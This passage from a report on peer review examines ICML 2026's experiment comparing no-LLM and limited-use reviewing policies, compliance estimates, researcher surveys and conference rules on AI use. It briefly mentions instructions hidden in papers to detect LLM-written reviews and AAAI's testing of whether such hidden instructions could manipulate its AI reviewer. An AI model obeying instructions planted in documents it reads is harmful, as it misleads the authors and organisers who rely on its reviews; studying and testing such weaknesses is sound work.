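Differences between the reviewers may explain some of the rest. Only about 60% of the reviews in the limited-use group were limited-use reviews, so if the rule alone had caused the 0.08 difference between papers, those reviews should have been rated about 0.14 higher than no-LLM reviews of the same paper. The comparison of randomised reviewers showed no difference, and its interval ends at 0.097, below 0.14. Perhaps people who preferred limited use wrote slightly longer and better reviews than average, or gained more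 from an LLM than people who had no preference. Either way, the evidence that limited use improved reviews is weak.

### Three measures of compliance

The hidden-instruction test was one of three ways to estimate how many reviewers followed their policy. Kim and colleagues also ran samples of the reviews through Pangram's detector and surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process.

| Measure | No-LLM policy | Limited-use policy |
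|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written, by the paper's policy | 47.8% | 63.0% |
| The same, for randomised reviewers | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who reported a forbidden use | 22.5% | 36.5% |

The hidden phrases give by far the lowest figure because they don't detect reviewers who asked an LLM about one theorem or pasted in a finished draft for polishing. Reviewers under the ban also had more reason to look for the phrases and delete them, which may explain part of the difference between 1.5% and 2.9%.

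Pangram can detect some of the polishing that the phrases miss. It classified 52.2% of reviews of no-LLM papers (45.9% to 58.4%) and 37.0% of reviews of limited-use papers (31.3% to 42.7%) as human-written, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. Most of the reviews not classified as human-written would have been legitimate under the limited-use policy, which allowed polishing, but under the ban they suggest a violation.

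When authors had insisted on the no-LLM policy, Pangram classified only 50.6% of their papers' reviews as human-written, no higher than the average for that policy. The share varied with reviewers' preferences as well as their instructions. It was 59.0% for reviewers who had chosen the no-LLM policy, 47.4% for those who had no preference and worked under it, and 29.0% for those who had chosen limited LLM use.

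The survey results and Pangram's results are hard to reconcile. If 22.5% of no-LLM reviewers used an LLM, and they used it for every review, Pangram should have detected LLM wording in at most about 22.5% of the reviews. It detected such wording in about half. The share should have been even lower than the survey's, because Pangram can't detect when a reviewer used an LLM only to understand the paper and, as Saha and colleagues found, it misses most polishing.

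Pangram rarely mislabels purely human writing in tests, so such errors are an unlikely explanation. Some reviewers may have used a grammar checker or translation tool that rewrote more than they realised, and not thought of it as an LLM. Pangram's detector also agreed with the one built by Duarte and colleagues only about 70% of the time on ICLR 2026 reviews that the latter had labelled fully human or fully AI-generated. Pangram's exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the true share of reviewers who broke the ban was probably well above 22.5%.

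### Who was missing from the survey

The survey ran for two weeks in July 2026, about two months after the review process ended, and 1,311 reviewers, about 7% of the total, gave valid responses. The organisers didn't invite people they had caught using an LLM under the ban. Among the no-LLM reviewers who responded, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. That share would have been about 26% if all 506 reviewers flagged by the hidden-instruction test had answered truthfully and everyone else had behaved like the respondents.

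The respondents were also unusually good reviewers. ICML gave its Gold award to the top 25% of reviewers, but 41% of respondents said they had received one. Kim and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, but the violation rates barely changed. They were 23.3% under the ban and 35.9% under limited use after reweighting. Reweighting can't correct for other differences, such as violators being less willing to answer a survey from the organisers who had punished their colleagues.

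Another 154 reviewers were unsure which policy they had worked under or didn't say. About 108 of them had used an LLM, based on subtraction from the published totals. Some had presumably forgotten their policy, but Kim and colleagues suggest that others may have been reluctant to name it. If all 108 had worked under the ban, about a third of the reviewers under that policy would have used an LLM, still well below Pangram's figure.

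### What violators did and why

The 36.5% of reviewers who broke the limited-use policy had done something more serious than having an LLM correct a sentence, which was enough to break the ban. Of all reviewers under the limited-use policy, 24.2% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or part of a review, and 14.8% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. (Reviewers could report several uses.) The policy didn't clearly address using an LLM to deal with authors' rebuttals, which 15.3% had done.

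The survey asked LLM users whether any of their use might have been inappropriate, and 527 answered. Those who said yes often blamed having too many papers and too little time. Others had been unsure how much help was acceptable, and one admitted being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Some felt their reviews were no longer completely their own.

Kim and colleagues call these reasons common but give no counts, so organisers can't tell how many violations each one caused. The question also covered "this or other review cycles", so some answers may concern other conferences. Uncertainty is a much better excuse under the limited-use policy, which depended on distinguishing help from judgement, than under a policy that prohibited LLMs at every stage.

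Time pressure may have affected reviewers under both policies, but it doesn't fully explain why some accepted a ban and then broke it. Reviewers who had no preference may have agreed to either policy without thinking much about how they worked. Others had to accept the ban because a paper they had written required it.

### Reported effects on time and quality

About 650 reviewers who used an LLM answered questions comparing reviewing with and without one, and most thought it had helped.

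| Aspect of reviewing | Decreased | No change | Increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 76.3% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Effort | 66.6% | 22.5% | 10.9% |
| Quality of the review | 3.4% | 20.4% | 76.2% |
| Confidence in the evaluation | 3.8% | 39.0% | 57.2% |
| Engagement in reviewing | 9.1% | 52.7% | 38.2% |
| Sense of owning the review | 11.1% | 68.6% | 20.3% |

Area chairs who used LLMs gave similar answers. Of 73 who replied, 72.6% said they had saved time and 68.5% said their meta-reviews had improved.

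The experiment offers little support for the claims about quality and confidence. Area chairs saw no difference in quality between the two randomised groups of reviewers, and the groups submitted almost identical confidence scores with their reviews. People may overestimate how much an LLM helps them. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shah in which reviewers' confidence in their own work had no correlation with its quality, judged by criteria such as the absence of false claims.

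The reported time savings are more believable, because people can tell that they finished early more easily than they can judge their own reviews. But the researchers didn't measure the hours that reviewers spent under each policy, and the survey results don't include how many hours an LLM saved. These missing figures are important because if limited LLM use gives about the same scores and decisions for much less work, an overstretched conference has good reason to prefer it.

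### Whether the ban did nothing

At least some reviewers followed the ban, despite the near-identical scores. Among the randomised reviewers, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written in the no-LLM group and 35.4% in the limited-use group, a difference of about 13 percentage points. With 500 reviews from each group, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of 609 reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned following the policy.

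A second reading is that LLMs don't affect reviews, since banning them changed so little. This goes too far as well, because the experiment compared two rules and not reviews written with and without an LLM. If the policy affected reviews only by changing how many people used an LLM, then:

effect of the policy = effect of using an LLM × difference in the share of reviews written with one

The size of that difference depends on which measure of compliance is right. It was 69 percentage points (91.5% minus 22.5%) according to the survey, but about 13 points according to Pangram. Suppose that using an LLM improves a review by half a standard deviation on the area chairs' scale. If the survey is right, the policy would then change average quality by about 0.35 standard deviations, which the experiment would easily have detected. If Pangram is right, the change would be only about 0.06, well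 within the range the experiment couldn't rule out.

The survey figure also includes reviewers who only asked an LLM to explain one definition, whereas the Pangram figure includes only reviews with LLM wording. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that casual help with understanding has little effect on scores, but weaker evidence about the effect of letting an LLM write much of a review.

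This matters for comparing the experiment with studies of existing reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used word frequencies to identify LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Across 10,945 papers that had both assisted and unassisted reviews, the assisted reviews gave scores about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale. Nearly all of the leniency was towards weak papers. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points for papers that another reviewer had rated 3 or below, and it disappeared for good papers.

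A quarter of a point at ICLR corresponds to roughly 0.14 points on ICML's six-point scale. With Pangram's 13-percentage-point difference in LLM use, the policy would have changed ICML's average scores by about 0.02, too little for the experiment to detect. With the survey's 69-percentage-point difference, it would have changed them by over 0.09, which is outside the interval for randomised reviewers. So ICML's result contradicts Sharma and colleagues only if the survey is much more accurate than Pangram.

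Unlike the experiment, their study can't rule out that reviewers who chose to use an LLM were more lenient anyway, perhaps because they knew less about the topic. *MELD* (2026), which introduces another detector, found that flagged and unflagged reviews at ICLR had similar ratings after calibration. It also found no consistent relation between a paper's share of flagged reviews and its chance of acceptance.

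*The AI Review Lottery* (2024) reported a larger effect. It matched ICLR 2024 papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, and found that receiving an AI-assisted review raised the acceptance rate by 3.1 percentage points. The ICML experiment couldn't repeat this test, because papers without any AI-assisted review had become rare. If Pangram's percentages are right and a paper's four reviewers acted independently, about 93% of no-LLM papers and 98% of limited-use papers had at least one such review.

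The experiment also does not show what would happen if a conference banned LLM use for all reviewers. Shah and colleagues stressed that the organisers put nobody who strongly preferred limited use under the no-LLM policy. Those reviewers might have broken a ban more often, or refused to review. The experiment does not show the effect of removing all restrictions either, because both policies kept some.

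A ban also has purposes that scores and decisions don't measure, such as respecting the wishes of authors who don't want an LLM to process their papers. The ban achieved this only in part, but the organisers could reasonably value it even if reviews and acceptance decisions stayed the same.

### The accuracy of the reviews

Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many real errors the reviewers found, how many of their criticisms were false, or whether their advice improved the papers. Two policies could produce the same average score even if reviewers missed more mistakes under one of them.

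The area chairs' ratings are a poor substitute. In the NeurIPS study by Goldberg and colleagues, different people evaluating the same review disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers. ICML's rating form also lists a review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated" under the lowest grade, so a chair who suspected an LLM could give a correct and useful review a zero. This would have lowered the ratings of limited-use reviews more often, and might have hidden an improvement.

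Other researchers have judged AI reviews by their results and reached conflicting conclusions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares how well human and AI reviews predicted decisions at ICLR 2026, using 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time. For papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%. All these figures measure agreement with the conference's decisions, which may themselves be wrong, and area chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked generated.

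King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found the opposite for journal articles. AI-generated reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews to be unusually good. Both findings could be right, because a review that researchers generate carefully for a study may be much better than one that a hurried reviewer pastes into a form. If conferences could obtain AI reviews of that quality, rules against delegating judgement might be depriving authors of better feedback. The ICML experiment couldn't have revealed this because neither policy allowed such reviews.

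NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment to test LLM assistance more directly. For each paper, it randomly assigned participating reviewers to work without an LLM, with an LLM and minimal guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. The same person could therefore review one paper with an LLM and another without one, which makes it easier to separate the tool's effect from the habits of people who choose to use it.

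## What researchers want the rules to be

After ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues also asked reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs what future rules should allow. Most of the 1,486 respondents would let reviewers use an LLM to polish their own text, understand a paper or find related work. Far fewer would let an LLM draft a review or judge a paper's originality.

### Which uses researchers would allow

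Respondents saw a list of ten reviewing activities and ticked those for which reviewers should be allowed to use an LLM, assuming every reviewer would obey the rules. The three most popular were the ones ICML's limited-use policy already allowed. No more than 6.7% of any group (reviewers who had used an LLM, reviewers who hadn't, and area chairs) wanted reviewers to do everything without one. A second question asked which aspects of a paper, such as soundness or originality, reviewers could use an LLM to assess. The share who answered "none" ranged from 8.3% to 27.9% across the groups.

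Reviewers who had used an LLM accepted more uses than other respondents. People also tended to favour help with their own kind of work. Area chairs were more willing than reviewers to allow help with combining several reviews, which is part of an area chair's job, but less willing to allow help with understanding papers or checking their correctness.

It is surprising that so few people rejected all LLM use, because authors had required the no-LLM policy for 29% of main-track papers. The question's wording probably explains much of the difference. Anyone who would let an LLM fix commas ticked a box, and so didn't count as wanting a complete ban. The question also told people to assume that everyone would follow the rules, although some favour a ban because they don't expect that to happen. But when the researchers dropped that assumption, only 29 of the 723 people who replied said that their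 preference would change. Another 315 said it wouldn't, and the rest described a policy without comparing it with their earlier answer.

Since the survey left out known violators and overrepresented good reviewers, it may understate support for delegating more of the work.

*The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 120 researchers in a neighbouring field. Seventy didn't use LLMs for reviewing, 39 used them to improve the presentation of their reviews, and 22 used them to sound more polite. A slight majority favoured their field exploring how best to use LLMs in reviewing.

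### Whether conferences should provide AI reviews

Two larger surveys covered AI-written reviews that a conference would provide alongside human reviews. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people involved in ICLR 2025 as authors, reviewers or organisers. It received 2,385 completed responses in August and September 2025, about 40% of them from PhD students.

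| | ICLR 2025 participants | ICML 2026 reviewers and chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should conferences provide official LLM-generated reviews to supplement human ones? | Should ICML consider piloting clearly labelled LLM-generated reviews alongside human ones? |
| Answers | 2,346 | 1,457 |
| In favour | 44.0% | 53.9% |
| Against | 56.0% | 29.9% |
| Unsure | Not reported | 16.1% |

Support seems to have grown, but the questions differed too much to show that anyone changed their mind. ICML asked only about considering a trial, and most of those in favour wanted it only for authors who opted in. Just 22.2% of respondents supported a trial covering all submissions. Someone could have opposed official AI reviews in 2025 and accepted an optional trial in 2026 without contradicting themselves.

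Rao and colleagues also found that about 72% of those asked thought publishing rejected papers under their authors' names could deter careless AI-generated submissions, but only 27% of respondents wanted conferences to publish all rejected papers. Many feared that reviewers at the next conference would mark a paper down if they knew it had been rejected before. Of 648 people who considered the trade-off, 45% preferred to deter very poor papers even if some legitimate ones were lost, while 38% preferred to keep the legitimate ones.

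### Surveys and online arguments

A few people can make an opinion seem common by repeating it online. In *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, describes how people spread the claim that Pangram is biased against African, Caribbean and non-native English writers. AI search results then repeated the claim, although no solid evidence supported it and existing audits of text by non-native speakers challenged it.

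The same caution applies to the disputes over hidden instructions at ICML and NeurIPS. The researchers who denounced the method spoke for themselves, and Shah had no count to back his claim of wide support. The ICML survey is more useful because Kim and colleagues sorted people's written answers by theme, which gives rough numbers for some of the positions.

### Reviewing as a duty owed by people

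Some researchers believe that scientists owe it to one another to read papers themselves, however good LLMs become. Among those who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 11.8% of the 609 ICML reviewers and 22.0% of the 82 area chairs gave this reason. One reviewer wanted the people judging their papers to read them and form their own opinions, and thought it only fair to do the same for others.

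PREreview, a site where researchers publish reviews of preprints, similarly expects people to author all reviews, but wants its policy to make AI use clear "without being punitive" (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*). Its staff had found reviews that seemed AI-written but had no declaration, as well as people who declared their AI use properly but published many reviews very quickly.

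People who defend human reviewing often add that LLMs are bad at it. Verma led a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from ACL's 2017 meeting. Four models accepted nearly all the papers and the other two accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. But the researchers gave the models no target acceptance rate, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so this argument could soon fail, if it hasn't already.

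King and Worthington, who found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts, describe two other comparisons with conflicting results. Two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-generated, rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. If AI reviews do turn out to be better, requiring reviewers to work without AI will give authors worse feedback.

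A defender can reply that reviewing has other purposes. In a 2016 study of 307 CHI reviewers that Kim and colleagues cite, the main motives were encouraging good research, giving back to the community and finding out about new work. An LLM might encourage good research as well as a person does, but a reviewer who delegates the reading learns little about new work. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, considers King and Worthington's method flawed but says their paper raises a fundamental question about what science is for.

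Turner (2026) argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that AI can help authors improve a paper, but an accountable editor, with human reviewers the editor trusts, should decide whether to publish it. Turner has experienced the delays that relying on people can cause. A paper he co-wrote about AI in peer review had been under review for over six months, partly because a reviewer was unavailable or unresponsive. His proposal seems the most defensible way to require human responsibility, because people still make the decisions and authors can still get useful comments from AI.

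### A ban as the only clear line

Others want a total ban for practical reasons. Some of the 29 ICML respondents who changed their preference argued that organisers can't check which tasks a reviewer gives to an LLM. A reviewer who is allowed to ask an LLM to explain a theorem can easily go on to ask it what is wrong with the paper. These respondents expected permitted uses to expand gradually, and they thought a ban was the only defensible rule even if some people broke it.

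The respondents who made this argument were anonymous, and CVPR gave other reasons for its own ban.

ICML's experience supports the worry about permitted uses, since over a third of reviewers under the limited-use policy admitted to a forbidden use. But more than a fifth of those under the ban also admitted to using an LLM, and the true share was probably higher. A ban makes it easier to tell whether a known use broke the rules, but it doesn't make hidden use much easier to find. It also takes language help away from reviewers who obey it, and nearly everyone surveyed would allow at least one kind of LLM help.

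### Rules that punish honest people

Other respondents who changed their preference concluded the opposite, that conferences should permit LLMs broadly and check the quality of reviews. They argued that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". In *AI in peer review: the elephant in the editorial room*, which Kim and colleagues cite, Giusy Rita Maria La Rosa and Mona Nasser likewise argue that prohibitions mainly give people a reason to hide what they do.

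Suppose a conference bans LLMs in peer review and assigns two reviewers five papers each. One obeys the ban, while the other saves several hours by using an LLM and rewrites its output well enough to avoid detection. The conference treats them the same, so only the reviewer who obeyed spends more time because of the ban.

Disclosure rules can have the same effect on authors. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes three requests in two months to review papers that seemed substantially AI-generated. Each came from a reputable journal that required authors to disclose AI use. The authors had disclosed their use only partly or not at all, and when Munger complained, the editors said they would take no action. An author who honestly discloses AI use at such a journal risks a lower rating, which a dishonest author can avoid with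 very little risk.

But a rule can influence people even if it can't catch them. Most of the ICML reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM mentioned the policy, and some of them would presumably have used one without it. Conferences can't reliably enforce confidentiality either, but that is a poor reason to let reviewers share unpublished papers. The difficulty of enforcement is a stronger argument against severe penalties that fall on a few careless people than against having a rule at all.

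### Judging the work instead of the tool

Munger thinks editors should reject bad AI-written articles because they are bad. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, also thinks that people can tell very little about the quality of research just from knowing that an LLM was involved. Bresnahan would rather know what the researchers tested, whether the evidence supports their conclusions, whether others can reproduce the work, and whether the authors understand it and accept responsibility.

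Daniele Loiacono, in the mailing-list discussion *Where we're at*, doubts that bans are a quick fix and sees little sense in sorting papers into human-written and AI-generated. In APS's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?*, a psychology journal editor argues that authors are already responsible for their manuscripts, whatever tools they use, and is not convinced that AI needs a new disclosure system. Brian Earp, who edits an ethics journal, writes in a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) that he is preparing a special issue in which authors will debate when, if ever, a philosophy or ethics journal should publish worthwhile work that an AI substantially generated.

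Many ICML respondents wanted conferences to apply the same principle to reviews. Reviewers would answer for everything in their reviews, and a poor or plainly LLM-generated review could get their own papers rejected or get them banned for several years. This would affect some reviewers who already use LLMs, since only 82.6% of 654 such reviewers said they would stand behind all the substantive claims in their ICML reviews.

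But somebody has to judge the quality, and conferences lack people with the time to do it. Software could take over some checks, but in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), Hullman warns against expecting too much of it. Hullman distinguishes basic integrity checks, such as looking for invented references or missing code, from checks that are supposed to identify good science, which might test whether a result is statistically significant or whether the researchers published their plan before collecting data.

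According to Jessica Hullman, no small, fixed set of such signals separates good research from bad. Once a conference checks for them, authors also have a reason to focus on passing the checks and neglect what the software doesn't reward, such as better theory or exploratory work. Hullman doesn't want to ban AI from reviewing for these reasons, but she wants the developers of review tools to state how they assume each signal relates to scientific quality. Researchers could then debate which mistakes they were willing to accept.

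### Fewer papers per reviewer

When 826 people suggested how reviewers could use LLMs and still produce good reviews of their own, their most common request to conferences was a lighter workload. They also wanted papers closer to their expertise and better rewards, such as free registration. Kim and colleagues partly agree. They think conferences without strong enforcement may do better with guidance, norms and incentives than with strict rules.

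Overload can also make itself worse. Jessica reports that TMLR, a machine learning journal, used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19. Hurried reviewers make more erratic decisions, which encourages authors to submit sloppy papers in the hope of getting lucky, and those papers add to the load.

Hardly anyone defends heavy workloads, but reducing them is difficult. ICML's 17,310 main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, just over five each. To lower the average to four without giving papers fewer reviews, the organisers would have needed about 5,400 more reviewers or nearly a quarter fewer papers. A lower average might not have reduced reviewers' use of LLMs much, since ICLR's reviewers averaged about four reviews each in 2026 and Pangram still labelled a fifth of those reviews as fully AI-generated.

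### The pledge to decline AI-written papers

Hullman and Auyon Siddiq, of the University of California, Los Angeles, maintain the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, the pledge to decline to review papers whose prose appears predominantly AI-generated. They argue that reviewers volunteer their judgement and more papers are competing for it, so reviewers may reserve it for papers whose authors were more clearly involved. They also hope that refusals will push journals and conferences to make authors more accountable.

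The pledge doesn't oppose all use of AI in scientific writing, and its maintainers don't regard detecting AI prose as a long-term solution. They recommend no particular method or standard of proof, only that reviewers have reasonable grounds and know the weaknesses of their evidence. They also don't condone breaking a reviewer agreement by uploading a confidential manuscript to a detection service.

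This last limit leaves reviewers with weaker evidence. They can rely on their own impression, as Munger does, or run an open-source detector on their own computer. But the open-source detectors that Saha and colleagues tested missed far more AI-generated reviews than Pangram did.

The pledge's website lists no signatories and gives no count. Reviewers can adopt the pledge by citing it when they decline an invitation, and the site provides a short reply for this purpose. The number of people who follow the pledge is therefore unknown, and its existence is weak evidence of what most researchers want.

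Bresnahan's argument counts against the pledge, although it wasn't a reply to it. If an LLM's involvement reveals little about a paper's quality, reviewers who follow the pledge will decline to review some good papers. Hullman and Siddiq can answer that declining a paper is not a verdict on it, since volunteers may choose how to spend their time. That is a good defence of an individual refusal, but refusals could still harm publishing. Editors who can't find a careful reviewer may settle for a less careful one, or for one who has an LLM write the review. At the ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, AI-generated reviews were more lenient towards heavily AI-generated papers. Unless editors and organisers respond as Hullman and Siddiq hope, the pledge could make such papers easier to publish.

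It also suits journals better than large conferences. A journal editor usually invites someone to review one paper, and they can decline without penalty. An ICML reciprocal reviewer receives several papers at once and could have their own submission rejected for neglecting them, so a doctoral student who shared Hullman's concerns would take a serious risk by refusing one.

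## Submission limits, permitted use and AI tools run by conferences

For 2027, several conferences have limited how many papers an author may submit, to address the large number of papers they receive. Organisers can enforce such a limit by counting names. Some conferences have replaced bans with disclosure rules, as FAccT did, or run their own AI tools. Disclosure rules and public submission put pressure on careless authors, and most of the AI tools are meant to help overloaded reviewers.

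### Limits on papers per author

For 2027, ICLR introduced a limit of 20 papers per author and allowed each author at most one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify as a reviewer, an author needs at least one accepted publication at a venue on ICLR's list, which covers the main conferences in machine learning, language processing, computer vision and robotics, as well as some journals.

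Suppose a professor is an author on 23 abstracts submitted to ICLR, three over the limit of 20. ICLR flags the excess before the full papers are due, and the professor's group can withdraw three submissions. The group can't remove the professor's name instead, because author lists can't change after the abstract deadline. If the group does nothing, the organisers reject the professor's papers at random until 20 remain, so a student's strong paper could be rejected while a weak one stays in.

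ICLR's chairs explained the limits with data from 2026. Of the roughly 20% of submissions without a qualified reviewer, about 15% had a single author, and about 40% had authors who had submitted more than one such paper. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these submissions and accepted those that went to full review at about half the usual rate for papers with an author on the program committee. (A quarter of 20% of 19,525 is about 980 papers, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported in total. The chairs may have included papers rejected for formatting, which the smaller figure leaves out.)

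Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, and nobody had more than 20 accepted. The chairs doubted that anyone could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, but they kept the limit that high because a stricter one, introduced at short notice, might have hurt junior researchers whose supervisors expect to be co-authors.

| Conference | Limit per author | Limit for newcomers |
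|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 | 1 paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors |
| AISTATS 2027 | 12 | 3 papers, whoever the co-authors are |
| STOC 2027 | 5 | No separate limit |

AISTATS counts authors as newcomers if they have never had a paper accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or AISTATS. A doctoral student with no publications could therefore submit up to 20 papers to ICLR with an experienced supervisor, but only three to AISTATS.

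### Gift authorship and other costs

The ICLR chairs admit that their limits will hurt some people who have done nothing wrong. These could include an established researcher from another field who has published only at venues that aren't on the list, or a junior researcher who has several good papers waiting because reviewers at earlier conferences treated them badly.

The limit for newcomers also encourages gift authorship, in which someone who did no work on a paper is listed as an author. Two newcomers with three papers could submit all three by adding a qualified colleague to two of them. The chairs say they are looking for such arrangements and have asked people to report them. They intended the 20-paper limit partly to stop one person from lending their name to a very large number of papers.

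ICLR's reviewing duties do little to deter this. If a paper has any qualified authors, one of them must be registered to review at least three papers, and anyone on three or more papers must review at least six. A researcher who lent their name to 20 papers could apparently meet both requirements with six reviews, although those papers would need about 80 reviews at the 2026 average of roughly four each. The AISTATS limit is harder to avoid because adding a senior co-author doesn't raise a newcomer's quota, but the limit also restricts a productive student whose papers are all genuine.

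### What the limits can have done

With both limits in force, ICLR received about 60,000 papers, three times as many as the year before. Judging by the 2026 figures, the limits were unlikely to prevent this growth. If ICLR 2026 had the same ratio of authors to papers as ICML, it had about 60,000 authors, of whom at most about 120 were on more than 20 papers. Even if each of them was on 30 papers and no two of them shared a paper, a limit of 20 would have removed only about 1,200 papers, or 6% of that year's submissions.

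The limit for newcomers would have removed less than 8% of papers. Of the 20% without a qualified reviewer, only 40% shared an author with another such paper, and each author could have kept one. The limit also doesn't restrict the number of newcomers, so 20,000 people without publications could each submit one paper.

The limits may still have prevented even more submissions. Newcomers in 2027 had better tools than those in 2026, and some might have submitted ten generated papers each if ICLR had let them. The chairs plan to share data on the outcome, but they don't appear to have published how many papers they rejected under the limits or how many of the 60,000 lacked a qualified reviewer. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much effect the limits had.

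Limits can also shift papers to other conferences. A researcher with more papers than ICLR allows could submit the rest to AISTATS less than two weeks later, so the limits should work better if conferences adopt them together.

Other organisers are trying to get more work from their existing reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* required authors to do more reviewing from May 2026. At NeurIPS 2026, area chairs who were also authors could not see the reviews of their own papers until they had finished all their meta-reviews, according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*. Hiemstra proposed a more radical solution, in which all conference speakers would be invited and everyone else would put their papers online.

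### STOC's public submissions

STOC's organisers worried that authors might use AI to produce a correct solution to an open problem without understanding the problem or the solution, and then be unable to answer basic questions about their paper at the conference. The organisers also expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800, and possibly many more if they did nothing.

After long debates, the 99-member program committee voted for a package of five changes, which STOC describes as experiments:

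- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Reviewers know who the authors are.
- The organisers post every submission publicly, and authors must consent to this.
- Authors must submit a video in which at least one of them explains the paper.
- Authors, reviewers and committee members may all use LLMs, but should fully disclose how.

Public submission removes the main confidentiality objection to using LLMs in reviewing. CVPR banned reviewers from pasting a paper into a chatbot partly because the company behind it might keep the text. If the paper is already on a public website with the authors' consent, the reviewer reveals nothing the company couldn't have read there. STOC's reviewers therefore don't need to check a service's privacy terms, whereas ICML's did. This reasoning applies only to the paper, not to a committee's private discussion of it.

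Publishing submissions lets people infer which papers were rejected, as they can at STOC by comparing the submissions with the program. Many researchers in the ICLR survey feared that a known rejection would count against a paper at the next conference. Publishing submissions would also suit computer vision less well than theory, because some employers in computer vision want submissions kept secret.

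Public submission also doesn't stop reviewers from delegating their judgement to LLMs. STOC expects them to use LLMs "to support, not replace, their judgment" and to describe their use in each review, but it can't easily check either. Similarly, QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing* requires reviewers for the quantum information conference to evaluate the paper personally, verify any AI analysis they rely on and disclose their AI use.

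The video tests authors more directly. It needn't be polished, it stays private, and reviewers can watch it if they suspect that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper. The SODA authors who admitted that they had never read their own submission would have found it much harder to present it in a video. A determined author could still read out an LLM-written script, so the video will probably expose careless authors more often than skilled cheats.

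### What ICLR authors disclosed

ICLR permits LLM use under stricter conditions than STOC. Authors must include a disclosure section, and reviewers must provide records of any LLM use. ICLR reserves the right to use these records and detection tools to find errors, and treats a low-quality review as a failure to meet the reviewing requirement. Its chairs also promised a blog post "soon" about reviewers who delegate their work to AI. It had not appeared by 24 November, when the newest post on the blog was still the one by Andreas and colleagues about a feedback tool for authors.

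The authors' statements are already public, and they suggest that the mandatory section gets people to say something about their AI use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) classified the statements in 160 randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions by the most extensive AI use each reported.

| Most extensive use disclosed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Help with writing, translation, figures or literature search | 61 |
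| Help with code | 37 |
| Help with research, such as ideas, analysis or proofs | 37 |
| Research work done largely by the AI itself | 24 |
| AI only as part of the method being studied | 1 |

None of the 160 papers reported that no AI was used. In 2026, ICLR required disclosure of AI use but did not require a dedicated section for it. Leysen and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 64% of submissions that year included a statement.

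The statements are often too vague to help a reviewer. One author wrote that AI was used to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean fixing commas or drafting every section. Leysen and colleagues classified such statements at the lowest level of AI use they could describe, so the table may understate how much work AI did. The table also depends entirely on what authors chose to reveal.

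### AI reviews at AAAI-26

In its 2026 cycle, AAAI became the first major conference to run AI reviews on every main-track paper that reached full review. Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review. The system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper, using credits donated by OpenAI. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked.

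The LLM examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Another automated check looked for problems such as text that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected the results. Before the conference, the organisers also tested whether instructions hidden in a paper could manipulate the system, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025).

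The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace human reviewers, but senior committee members could read them when deciding which papers advanced to the second phase of reviewing. Only authors whose papers advanced could respond, so an AI review could contribute to an early rejection before the authors had a chance to correct it.

Survey participants rated individual reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six criteria, with the largest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61). Participants rated them worse than human reviews for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

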